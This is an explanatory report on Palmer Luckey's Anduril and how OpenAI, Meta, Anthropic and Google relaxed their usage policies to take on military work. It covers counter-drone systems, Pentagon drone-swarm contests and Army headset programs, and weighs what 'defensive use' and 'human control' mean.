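# Palmer Luckey and the entry of frontier AI companies into defense work

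## Palmer Luckey, Anduril and the limits AI companies set on military work

Palmer Luckey, born in 1992, is an American entrepreneur who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus and later co-founded Anduril Industries, which makes drones, missiles, sensors and the software that connects them. Anduril partnered with OpenAI in December 2024 and with Meta in May 2025. Over the same period, several frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose models) dropped rules that had kept their products away from the military. Luckey argues that elected officials, not companies, should make such rules.

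### From Oculus to Anduril

Luckey started building virtual-reality headsets at 16. The headsets then on sale were heavy, expensive and slow to respond when the wearer moved, and he worked through dozens of designs to fix this. In 2012 he founded Oculus and raised $2.4 million on Kickstarter for the Rift headset. Facebook, now Meta, bought the company in 2014, for $2 billion according to SpaceDaily's *OpenAI to partner with military defense tech company* (2024).

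Luckey left Facebook in March 2017, and the reason is still disputed. Six months earlier, the press had reported that he gave $10,000 to a pro-Trump group that put up a billboard attacking Hillary Clinton, and some game developers threatened to stop supporting Oculus. Luckey says he lost his job because of the donation. Facebook has always denied that politics played any part. *Anduril and Meta let bygones be bygones* (Nusca, 2025) described the departure as a firing that followed staff uproar over the gift. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2018 that Luckey had negotiated a payout of at least $100 million after hiring an employment lawyer. The payout suggests that Facebook saw some legal risk, but it doesn't establish why he left.

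Within weeks Luckey was setting up Anduril. Three of the other founders, Trae Stephens, Matt Grimm and Brian Schimpf, had worked at Palantir, a data-analysis contractor to the military and the intelligence agencies, and the fourth, Joe Chen, came from Oculus. They planned to combine cheap hardware with sophisticated software, as Oculus had, in an industry that Luckey considered stagnant. Anduril started with surveillance towers for the US border and now also sells reconnaissance drones, drones that ram other drones, cruise missiles, underwater vehicles and a military headset, EagleEye. Novelly (2026) reported in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* that the Air Force chose Anduril in June 2026 as one of two companies to build the first "drone wingmen", uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted ones.

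Some of these products come close to being autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The Bolt-M is a backpack-sized drone that carries up to three pounds of explosive. An operator picks the target and the angle of attack, and the drone carries out the attack itself. Used this way, the Bolt-M falls just short of the definition because a person chooses the target.

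Lattice is the software that connects Anduril's products. Military sensors belong to different units, run on different networks and produce data in incompatible formats, so forces have traditionally sent the data to a central hub for processing before anyone else could use it. That takes time and depends on long-range links that an enemy can jam. Breaking Defense's *Decentralizing battle data* (2024) explains that Lattice Mesh, the networking part of the system, instead gives a frontline unit translators for more than a hundred types of sensor, so the unit can read their data directly. Lattice then combines the readings into one picture. In a base-security system described by the defense publisher Janes, the software detects, classifies and tracks an intruder or drone, alerts an operator and offers options for responding. This makes it well suited to run a counter-drone system, which combines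 sensors, software and weapons or jammers to detect, identify and stop hostile drones. The Pentagon signed a three-year, $100 million contract to expand Lattice Mesh in late 2024, and the Army has since picked the software to link its counter-drone equipment, Janes reported.

Anduril has grown very fast. An employee share sale in October 2026 valued it at about $90 billion, up from $61 billion in May, according to Dina (2026) in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*. In June 2025 it was valued at $30.5 billion. Revenue doubled to $2.2 billion in 2025 and the workforce nearly doubled, according to a letter to investors from Schimpf, the chief executive, quoted in Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026). The company now employs about 7,000 people. For 2026, it expected about $4.3 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $1.2 billion,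 Weinberg reported in *Anduril Forecasts More Than $4 Billion in Sales, $1 Billion in Losses*. The October valuation is therefore roughly twenty times this year's expected sales. By comparison, Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, was worth $130 billion in July, according to Jeans and Wang (2026) in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*. Luckey now also has a government role as a co-director of the Pentagon's Project Meridian, Ramesh (2026) noted in *Anduril sets $90 billion valuation in employee share sale*.

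### What a usage policy can restrict

Anduril was founded to serve the military, whereas most frontier AI companies began with consumers and businesses in mind. These companies wrote usage policies, which set rules for what customers may do with their models. A policy can restrict who uses a model, for what purpose, or how. Companies can drop one of these limits and keep the others, so a company reported to have "lifted its military ban" may still restrict some military work.

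OpenAI's old ban on "military and warfare" named an activity, but it worked as a limit on the customer. The wording was so broad that it seemed to rule out any official use by the Pentagon, including paperwork, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) pointed out.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit anyone from using the company's services for "weapons development, procurement, or use". The rule restricts what the services are used for, whoever the customer is, so an army could still have a model summarize maintenance records.

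Limits on how military AI is used concern how much control people keep. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI refuses to support systems that identify, select and engage targets on their own "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". It does not forbid help with targeting in itself. Nor does it require a person to approve each action, provided that people have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the length of time. "Human control" can thus mean that a person approves every shot, or that a person sets an area and a time limit and lets the system work within them. Much of the later argument about military AI concerns the difference between these two meanings.

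OpenAI now requires its own review and approval for any national-security use, and it may grant individual partners exceptions to its general prohibitions, so the contract matters more than the published policy. The released language from OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This adds no requirement of human control beyond those the government has already set for itself.

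### Project Maven and the retreat from the limits

The best-known early limit came out of a staff revolt at Google. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used image recognition to identify objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology. When employees found out, several thousand signed a letter asking the company to leave the war business, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said Google would still work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. For some years the backlash was the standard example of what could happen to an AI company that took defense work. *Big AI Pursues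 Military Contracts*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats it as background to the deals of 2024.

OpenAI was the first of these companies to change its policy on military work. On January 10, 2024, it rewrote its usage policy, removing the words "military and warfare" but keeping a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. In its changelog, the company described the revision as making the policies "clearer" and more specific to each service, and did not mention the military. The Intercept noticed the deletion two days later. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, then said the company wanted to pursue national-security uses that fit its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson told Verdict that it had been unclear whether the old policy's wording on "military" use allowed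 such projects.

That is a fair point about a vague rule, but a narrow exception for cybersecurity would have dealt with it. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, told The Intercept that the new text replaced safety with legality, since much weapons development and warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, expected the narrower ban to allow work on systems that support weapons, such as command and control. Eleven months later, OpenAI agreed to do roughly that kind of work with Anduril, on defense against drones.

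Two more companies followed within a week of each other. On November 4, 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to US defense and national-security agencies and their contractors. The company's announcement, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), listed fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Llama's use policy had prohibited military use, and Gizmodo called the announcement a shift away from that policy. The prohibition had mostly restrained those who chose to obey it, because anyone can download Llama and run it on their own machines, where Meta cannot see what they do.

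Anthropic announced on November 7, 2024 that Palantir and Amazon Web Services would supply its Claude models to US intelligence and defense agencies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) summarized the stated tasks as finding patterns in large amounts of data, reviewing documents and helping officials prepare for time-sensitive operations. Anthropic had already said in June 2024 that it would write exceptions into its contracts with selected agencies, for instance for foreign intelligence analysis, while keeping its prohibition on designing or using weapons, so "reversal" is too strong a word for the November announcement.

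On February 4, 2025, Google deleted its 2018 weapons pledge from its AI principles. On paper, this went further than OpenAI's change, which had allowed military customers but kept the company's rule against weapons.

The Pentagon then began to buy from these companies directly. In June 2025 it awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to prototype advanced AI for national-security work. In July it awarded Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts for the same purpose, each also worth up to $200 million. Anthropic said in its announcement that Claude was already being used in work on classified networks through Palantir. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon openly disputed the company's remaining limits on military work.

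### Why the companies changed course

When the companies explained their military work, they talked mostly about democracies and China. In October 2024 OpenAI wrote that AI could strengthen democratic values or undermine them. When it announced its agreement with Anduril, both companies said the work would help the United States keep its edge over China. Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that one open-source standard for AI would come to dominate the world, as Linux and Android had in their fields, and that it should be American. Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explaining their company's change, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it.

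Some independent evidence supports the China explanation. Days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes. PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models* reports that Meta called the use unauthorized and the model outdated. If Chinese military researchers could use Llama while American ones could not, the ban was hard to defend. But the Reuters report cannot have been the whole cause, because Clegg said Lockheed Martin and Oracle were already using Llama, which would have taken more than a few days to arrange. The argument was also convenient for Meta. Fortune (2024) noted that Clegg used the phrase "open source" thirteen times just after the body that coined the term had published a definition of open-source AI that Llama failed to meet. On this reading, Meta wanted official approval of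 Llama as the American standard.

Outsiders most often cite revenue as the companies' motive. Within days of OpenAI's change, Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower rule could open up a lucrative market. Nusca made the same argument about Meta in a newsletter, citing the $156 billion that the Pentagon had spent on contracts in the first seven months of fiscal 2025. AI companies received far smaller sums. OpenAI put its annual revenue at about $10 billion in June 2025, so even the full $200 million would have been 2% of one year's sales. Revenue is a better explanation if the companies expected much larger contracts, which is plausible but hard to document from outside.

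The war in Ukraine has the least support of the usual explanations, at least as a direct cause. It showed what cheap drones can do, and Albon, a reporter for the defense outlet C4ISRNET, cited drone attacks there and in the Middle East as background to OpenAI's work with Anduril. That helps explain why the Pentagon wanted counter-drone systems, but not why OpenAI rewrote a general policy almost two years after Russia's full-scale invasion. Neither Felix, in the emails The Intercept quoted, nor Clegg mentioned Ukraine.

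The change of administration does not easily explain the companies' move into defense work, because three of them had opened their models to it before Donald Trump took office. OpenAI dropped its ban ten months before Trump won the 2024 election. Meta's announcement came the day before the vote and Anthropic's two days after it, too soon for either to be a response to the result. The Biden administration had also encouraged the shift, and its October 2024 memorandum told national-security agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. Trump's return may well have affected what came later. Google dropped its pledge two weeks after the inauguration, and the large contracts followed that summer. In September 2025, Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) endorsed the new administration's AI Action Plan.

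## The OpenAI partnership and the idea of defensive use

On December 4, 2024, eleven months after OpenAI dropped its ban on military work, the company and Anduril announced that they would work together on defenses against drones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called the deal OpenAI's most significant push into defense up to then. Drone defense was one of the easier kinds of military work to justify in public, because its stated purpose was to protect soldiers from attack.

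### What the companies announced

The companies planned to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's equipment and Lattice, according to the announcement published by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*. They did not commit to a product, only to "explore" how the models could pull together urgent data, reduce human operators' workload and give them a clearer picture of the sky.

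The announcement did not specify which models would do this. It mentioned GPT-4o and o1, two of OpenAI's leading models at the time, only to describe what the company makes. The choice would have mattered because o1 spent extra time reasoning before it answered, and a counter-drone system may have only seconds to respond.

Besides its equipment, Anduril mainly contributed a library of data on drone threats and counter-drone operations, which the companies would use to train the models. The companies did not describe the library's contents. A general-purpose model learns mostly from published text and images, which include few military sensor records. Training on such records could teach it, for example, which combinations of speed, height and radio signal usually indicate an attack drone.

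The companies promised "robust" oversight and said "technically-informed protocols emphasizing trust and accountability" would guide the work, but they named no overseer and published no protocols. They also gave no deployment date and, as Albon noted, did not disclose whether any funding was attached. They did not explain who would authorize fire. Schimpf spoke of helping operators make faster and more accurate decisions, which implies that a person decides. But the companies also promised to improve how systems "respond" to threats, which could mean anything from issuing an alert to launching a missile.

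### How a counter-drone system works

A counter-drone system has to detect an object, track it, identify it, decide what to do and stop it. Language models could help with some of these steps much more than with others.

Detection relies on radar, cameras, microphones and receivers that pick up a drone's radio link. Small drones reflect little radar energy and often fly low, where buildings and birds produce confusing echoes. Specialized signal-processing software sorts these readings many times a second. A language model would slow this process and probably add little benefit.

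Tracking means joining separate detections of an object into a path. The software estimates the object's position and speed, predicts where it will be a moment later, compares the prediction with the next reading and corrects the estimate. This is repetitive arithmetic that must be done on a strict schedule. A language model generates its answer piece by piece, takes a variable amount of time and can get the numbers wrong, so it is a poor substitute for a conventional tracking program.

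Language models could be more useful for identification. An image classifier can judge whether a shape looks like a drone, but not whether the drone belongs to a neighboring unit. A language model could compare the drone's track with flight notices, radio logs and the schedule of friendly flights, then alert the operator that it matches a reconnaissance drone due back at that hour. But models sometimes produce fluent, false statements, and a tired operator with a minute to act may not check them.

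A model could also help with the decision by summarizing the rules of engagement, showing that debris would fall on a hospital, or comparing the available weapons. Much of this is better done before an attack, when there is time to check the advice. During the attack, a short list of options prepared in advance is safer than text the model generates on the spot.

Defenders may use jamming, nets, guns, lasers or an interceptor such as Anduril's Roadrunner to stop the drone. Albon reported that an unnamed Pentagon customer had ordered 500 Roadrunner systems for $250 million. Jamming works poorly against a drone that needs no radio link. An interceptor has to correct its course continuously, which also requires specialized software.

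Where the model runs also matters. Interference and limited bandwidth can disrupt battlefield communications (DroneDJ, 2026), so a system that depends on a distant data center may lose access to its model when it needs it. A smaller model on a local computer avoids this problem but is usually less capable. In its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI limited its models to cloud networks and excluded "edge systems", which Fortune (2026) said could include aircraft and drones.

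An example with invented figures shows how little time a base has to stop a drone. A radar first detects the drone 3 kilometers away, flying straight at the base at 30 meters a second, so it will arrive in 3,000 ÷ 30 = 100 seconds. The base wants to stop it at least 500 meters out, using an interceptor that flies at 60 meters a second. The interceptor needs about 8 seconds to cover 500 meters, while the drone flies 250 meters. The base must therefore launch by the time the drone is 750 meters away, 75 seconds after detection.

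| Time after detection | Distance of drone | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 3,000 meters | Radar detects an object |
| 10 seconds | 2,700 meters | Software has a reliable track |
| 25 seconds | 2,250 meters | Operator has an identification |
| 75 seconds | 750 meters | Last moment to launch |
| 83 seconds | 500 meters | Interceptor meets drone |
| 100 seconds | 0 meters | Drone would reach the base |

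The operator has 50 seconds to decide. If a language model takes 5 seconds to summarize the evidence, the drone flies 150 meters closer in that time, but the operator still has long enough to decide. If a hill hides the drone until it is 1 kilometer away, the last moment to launch comes about 8 seconds after detection, before the software has a reliable track. If twenty drones arrive together, an operator who handles them one at a time has 2.5 seconds for each.

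In those last two cases, the base may have to let the system fire without human approval. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of its AI work, described a similar case to Pirate Wires (2026), in which hundreds of drones, too many for people to fight off, descend on a sleeping base at night and an AI-assisted laser shoots them down. Michael said Anthropic agreed to an exception to its terms for this scenario. A laser that fires without human approval is an autonomous weapon, even if it only protects a base. A promise to work only on defense therefore doesn't settle how much control people keep, and the case for giving up some of that control is strongest in defense against fast attacks.

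### The staff objections

Some OpenAI employees were unconvinced that the work would stay defensive. They raised concerns on internal forums the day the companies announced the deal, in messages reviewed by the Washington Post. According to a summary of the Post's report in The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, they asked for more transparency and wanted to know how OpenAI would keep its technology from being used against crewed aircraft or for other military purposes. One employee accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker, and another worried about OpenAI's reputation. Other employees supported the deal.

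OpenAI's leaders replied that the partnership covered only defensive systems. They also argued that democratically elected governments should have the best technology, since authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Some employees answered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies.

The project focused on uncrewed aircraft, but the question about crewed aircraft was a good one because the announcement also listed "legacy manned platforms" among the threats facing American and allied forces. The leaders' reported answer described what OpenAI intended, but did not mention a contract term, a technical block or an audit that would hold Anduril or the military to that intention.

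### Hard cases for "defensive use"

The announcement did not define defensive use. A reasonable definition is using force, or software that supports force, to stop an attack that is under way or about to begin. Luckey has questioned what the word "defensive" covers. Even with a definition, some cases are hard to classify.

A defensive system might mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone. A light plane with a broken transponder, the device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity, might fly low and slow toward a base and match the expected profile of an attack drone. Shooting it down would be defensive in purpose but would still kill the people on board. People make this kind of mistake without language models too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Because the word "defensive" describes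 only the purpose of a use and not how often it goes wrong, a better safeguard would be a measured error rate, together with a rule that the system must hold fire when its sensors disagree.

Another is a counter-drone unit that protects an advancing army. Suppose a column of tanks crosses a border and the invaded country sends drones against it. Shooting down those drones stops an attack on soldiers, so it fits the definition, but it also helps the invasion succeed. OpenAI and Anduril promised to protect American and allied personnel, whatever those personnel were doing. A company that objected to the invasion would need to restrict which customers or campaigns it supported, because restricting the type of system would not help. This is why the employees' remark about authoritarian allies mattered.

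The reuse of defensive software for attack is probably the hardest problem for an AI supplier. Tracking software estimates an object's position and course in the same way whether the object is approaching a base or fleeing from one. A receiver that detects a drone's radio link may also help locate its pilot, whom artillery could then attack. Anduril already sells software for both defense and attack. *The American Dynamism 50*, a list of defense and industrial companies from the venture capital firm a16z, describes an Anduril system that combines drone and satellite data to help Air Force pilots "locate targets".

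A supplier could try to prevent reuse for other purposes by training a model only for counter-drone work, restricting it by contract and inspecting the records of its use. But narrow training makes the model less useful, and the military may refuse inspections of classified operations. Without any such measure, calling the software "defensive" describes its first use but gives little assurance about later ones.

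### After the announcement

Web searches in late 2026 found no fielded product from the partnership. This doesn't show that the project failed, because the work could be classified or could be part of Lattice without OpenAI's name on it. But outsiders can't yet judge whether the models improved drone defense or whether the promised oversight worked. OpenAI's June 2025 contract with the Pentagon doesn't help answer either question, because it covers military healthcare, the analysis of program data and cyber defense, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

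OpenAI's next reported drone work had a different purpose. On January 13, 2026, the Pentagon opened a contest, with up to $100 million in prizes, for software that would let a commander direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles by voice, text or touch. Under the rules in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), companies could enter only before the first round, and those that failed a round would drop out. Michael Dodd, the unit's acting deputy director, said the software would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of the vehicles.

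The plan had five phases over six months, starting with software and ending in live tests. Later phases included "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", according to *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. Bloomberg took Dodd's remark to mean that the military would use the drones for attack.

For its drone swarm trial, the Pentagon selected two bids that listed OpenAI as a partner, one of them led by Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles. Defense Magazine's *SpaceX Enters the Pentagon’s High-Stakes Race for Voice-Controlled Drone Swarms* also named Sierra Nevada Corporation and Noda AI as partners. Two people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that OpenAI's models would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice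 Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). The models would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets.

In 2024, OpenAI's leaders had defended the Anduril deal by pointing to its defensive purpose. In the swarm contest, the model's role was limited, but it was part of a system that could be used to attack. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's support would stay within its usage policies. Those policies prohibited weapons development, so that position depends on treating the translation software as separate from the weapons it helps to direct.

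Translating orders is not always separate from controlling the drones. A commander might say, "Search the harbor and stop any boat that leaves." The software has to turn "stop" into blocking, disabling or sinking, and determine whether "any boat" includes a fishing boat. Those choices affect who gets hurt, even if another program steers the drones and fires. Showing the commander the exact instructions before the drones act would reduce the risk, if there is time to read them. The Decoder reported that several defense officials told Bloomberg they wanted generative AI limited to translation, with no control of the drones.

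Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI, which had just announced their merger, entered the Pentagon's drone swarm contest together and reportedly worked on the whole project. Musk had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015. Google also won a place, then withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google had deleted its pledge against weapons work a year earlier, so its withdrawal shows that a company can turn down such work without a published rule against it.

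Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over the company's own limits. It offered to have Claude translate a commander's intent and coordinate a fleet of drones, but without autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. This was a larger role than the one reported for OpenAI. A person familiar with the proposal told Bloomberg that Anthropic saw no conflict with its ban on fully autonomous weapons, because a human could monitor the swarm and stop it. The company also proposed joint research with the Pentagon on how to develop and evaluate autonomous weapons safely. The Pentagon did not select the bid, and Bloomberg could not find out why.

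The contest has run longer than the planned six months, and the Pentagon has not named a winner. On November 19, 2026, the Pentagon said the software program had advanced and that it would publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

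## The Meta partnership and the idea of dual-use technology

On May 29, 2025, Anduril and Meta announced that they would build extended reality (XR) equipment for the American military. XR covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality, usually experienced through a headset or glasses. Luckey was working again with the company he had left in 2017, on the kind of product that had made him rich.

### What the companies announced

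Meta would bring its augmented-reality technology and AI, and Anduril would bring Lattice, according to AFP's *Meta and Anduril join forces on battlefield tech* (2025). In a release that ASDNews published as *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military* (2025), the companies promised to improve soldiers' perception and give them "intuitive control of autonomous platforms". The term "autonomous platforms" could refer to camera drones or armed ones.

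The companies said private capital had paid for the work so far, and that parts originally built for consumers would save the military billions of dollars. But the Army was always the intended customer. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that the two companies had already bid together for an Army headset contract worth up to about $100 million. Nusca saw another commercial motive, since the deal put Meta in a better position to sell its Llama models to the military.

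### The Army's first attempt

The Army had already tried to turn a commercial headset into combat equipment. In November 2018 it hired Microsoft to build the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), based on Microsoft's HoloLens, under an agreement worth up to $22 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026). Each soldier would wear a see-through display, a computer, a radio and three batteries. The display combined thermal and low-light images with navigation and would also show the view from the soldier's rifle sight over a wireless link, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E.

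In 2022 tests, soldiers using the IVAS headset hit fewer targets, and engaged them more slowly, than with their existing equipment, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*. Some suffered headaches, neck strain and motion sickness. The Pentagon's inspector general warned that year that the Army had never defined how much user acceptance it needed, and so risked spending nearly $22 billion on something soldiers might not want.

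The Army kept buying the headsets anyway. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* that the program went into production with little evidence from realistic testing. After soldiers criticized version 1.0, the Army bought version 1.1 without any operational test. Nearly 10,000 headsets from the two versions are now obsolete and in storage. The Army cannot update them or reuse their parts because the design did not allow major components to be swapped. Including development, the program cost about $1.8 billion, or roughly $180,000 for each headset in storage.

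Accounts of the last version, 1.2, conflict. In early 2025 an Army general told Breaking Defense that soldiers had given it "really great feedback". After the program ended, an Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose that version 1.2 had fixed the low-light and reliability problems well enough but cost too much to mass-produce. But GAO found that version 1.2 had not adequately fixed the earlier problems and that users considered it less useful than their old equipment. The Army canceled an operational assessment, scheduled for April 2025, that might have settled the question.

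That same month the Army approved Microsoft's February request to transfer the contract to Anduril and decided not to produce any more IVAS headsets. Anduril therefore became the lead contractor on a program that was ending, rather than inheriting $22 billion of orders. It also got about 400 version 1.2 headsets to learn from and the chance to compete for the successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC).

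The Army has since paid three companies to develop rival prototypes. Anduril and the startup Rivet announced their awards in September 2025, and DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025) named Meta as one of Anduril's partners. Elbit America announced the third award in March 2026 (Hartley, *ELBIT AMERICA AWARDED U.S. ARMY CONTRACT*, 2026).

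| Company | Prototype award | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Rivet | $195 million | 41% |
| Anduril | $159 million | 34% |
| Elbit America (now Twenty-Six Defense) | $120.5 million | 25% |
| Total | $474.5 million | 100% |

Anduril's award is less than 1% of the $22 billion ceiling on the Microsoft agreement and is not the largest of the three. Anduril has separate Army software work. Rivet has delivered 70 prototypes of a lighter product, rugged smart glasses, according to *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026). An Anduril executive expects the Army to narrow the field and award a production contract in fiscal 2028 at the earliest.

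### EagleEye

Anduril unveiled its own headset family, EagleEye, in October 2025. It comes in helmet, visor and glasses versions, and Anduril built one variant for the Army program. The partners include Meta, Oakley and the chipmaker Qualcomm, according to *Anduril unveils EagleEye super soldier helmets for Army SBMC program* (Maher, 2025).

Luckey told DefenseScoop that soldiers want to see the enemies "that somebody has located", the positions of their own side, their route and the places where they can stand "to not get blown up". Suppose a drone detects a gunman behind a wall. Lattice can combine the drone's reading with others and send a position to the headset. The headset has to track the wearer's position and head direction, draw a marker at the right spot on the wall, and redraw it as the head moves. If the marker lags, the soldier may watch the wrong spot. Lag can also make the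 wearer ill, because the eyes and the inner ear sense different movements.

Overt Defense's *AUSA 2025* (2025) quotes Luckey promising soldiers "an AI partner embedded in your display". Much of this is what Lattice already does, with the results shown in front of the soldier's eyes. Anduril wants to go further. Quay Barnett, who runs its soldier-equipment business, said the company was spending its own money on voice control and saw a lot of potential in frontier models worn on the body. It isn't clear which of EagleEye's AI features, if any, use Meta's models.

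The wearer can also send orders to drones. Soldiers in Louisiana used version 1.2 headsets in August 2025 to identify targets and task reconnaissance drones, according to an Army photo caption, Montanaro's *Soldier Borne Mission Command Surrogate System C1M1 2025* (2025). Luckey also wants soldiers to control loitering munitions, drones that circle an area and then dive into a target and explode. He did not describe the steps between a soldier marking a target and the munition attacking it. Barnett said a redesigned controller had cut some functions from 21 button clicks to two, which is a clear improvement for opening a menu, though an extra click may be justified for an order to attack.

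### What the 2026 tests found

So far, the public evidence on EagleEye comes almost entirely from Anduril. Luckey said in 2025 that "nobody is getting sick" using the hardware, except perhaps in something like a roller-coaster simulation. In August 2026, Barnett told reporters that soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment had tried the Army version two weeks earlier at the company's Seattle test site, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to quote their feedback. The company first described the headsets as "delivered", then clarified that it still owned them and had not formally delivered them under the contract.

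The Army does not appear to have published any findings from these tests. DOT&E plans to cover SBMC in its future annual reports, which should provide a more independent view. Anduril also says it used 260,000 hours of soldier input from IVAS to design the system (Seck, 2026, *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*). But IVAS failed partly because the program collected complaints without fixing their causes, so those hours are weak evidence that the new headset works.

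The first version uses glasses made with Meta and Oakley, with a night-vision bar that folds down over them after dark. The complete display weighs about 110 grams, which should help with the neck strain. But Barnett acknowledged that Anduril did not believe this design was "the right solution for nighttime use". The Army has approved a redesign that puts digital night vision closer to the eye. Anduril says it will give a field of view about 70% wider than current night-vision systems. The company will deliver 170 prototypes of the redesign, and testing should start in late January or early February 2027.

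### Does a consumer display become part of a weapon?

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, but some products need much more adaptation than others. A truck engine can go into an army truck unchanged, while a headset may need new sensors, software and controls before a soldier can fight in it. The more a company has to change its product for combat, the less we can learn about the military version from the civilian one.

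Meta's technology could also save money on the display while the military parts remain expensive, which would limit the promised savings. IVAS started from a commercial headset too, and the Army still spent $1.8 billion without getting equipment it could use. Consumer companies rarely design for total darkness, a heavy helmet or a rifle sight. Anduril seems to have had the same problem at night, although the glasses may be good enough by day.

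Critics of military headsets made their main argument years before Meta partnered with Anduril. In February 2019, a group of Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel the HoloLens contract. They said they had not signed up to develop weapons, and that the headset would help soldiers kill while making war feel like a video game. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms.

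The employees were right about the purpose of the headset. DOT&E wrote that the Army intended IVAS to "increase soldier lethality", and the link to the rifle sight directly served that purpose. In his reply, Nadella argued about who should decide how the military uses technology and did not really dispute what the headset was for.

Defenders can also point out that the same display protects soldiers by showing them where friendly troops are, which makes them less likely to shoot one another. In *Turning Soldiers into Superheroes*, a post announcing the takeover of IVAS, Luckey argued that its training system alone could save many lives, because the United States loses more troops in training than in combat. But the post also described pairing soldiers with "weaponized robotics", so Luckey was not presenting the headset only as safety equipment.

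American export law generally treats a component as military if its maker specially designed it for a military product, and as civilian if it matches one in ordinary commercial production. An unmodified consumer lens would therefore probably still count as civilian even inside EagleEye. The rule is sensible for customs officers, who have to decide what may leave the country, but it is little help in judging the moral responsibility of a company that helps design the finished system.

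Whether a headset counts as part of a weapon system depends largely on what the soldier does with the display. A headset that shows a map is no more a weapon component than a paper map is. But when a soldier uses it to choose a target and send a loitering munition, it can reasonably be called part of the weapon system, because it does the same job as an armed drone's control station. Luckey's best reply would be that soldiers already do such things with phones and laptops, and nobody calls the companies that make them arms makers. But a phone company that sells to everyone has not agreed to build a drone controller, whereas Meta agreed to "design, build, and field" products for directing autonomous machines, knowing who would use them.

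There is some reason to think supplying a headset is morally safer than supplying a model, because a screen only displays what other software has decided. If a model labels a farmer as a gunman, it has contributed to the decision to shoot, and the soldier may have no way to notice the error. Problems with a headset, such as a dim screen or headaches, are easier to spot. But a red marker on a person can be very persuasive, whoever wrote the software behind it. The Congressional Research Service warned that an enemy who gained control of the headset system could make it misidentify people, causing soldiers to kill civilians or one another, or could take command of American drones.

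Control after the sale also matters. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it, monitor its use or withdraw it. Meta can do little of this with a headset it has handed over or a Llama model that the customer runs on its own computers. A supplier that gives up this control has to consider more of the moral questions before the sale.

### Whether Luckey persuaded Meta

Luckey has reportedly claimed that he persuaded Meta and other technology companies to work with the military. In the post about IVAS, he made the more modest claim that he had bet Anduril could pull people out of the big technology companies and put them to work on national problems. Recruiting engineers is easier to demonstrate than changing a company's policy, though most of Anduril's other founders had already worked for a military contractor.

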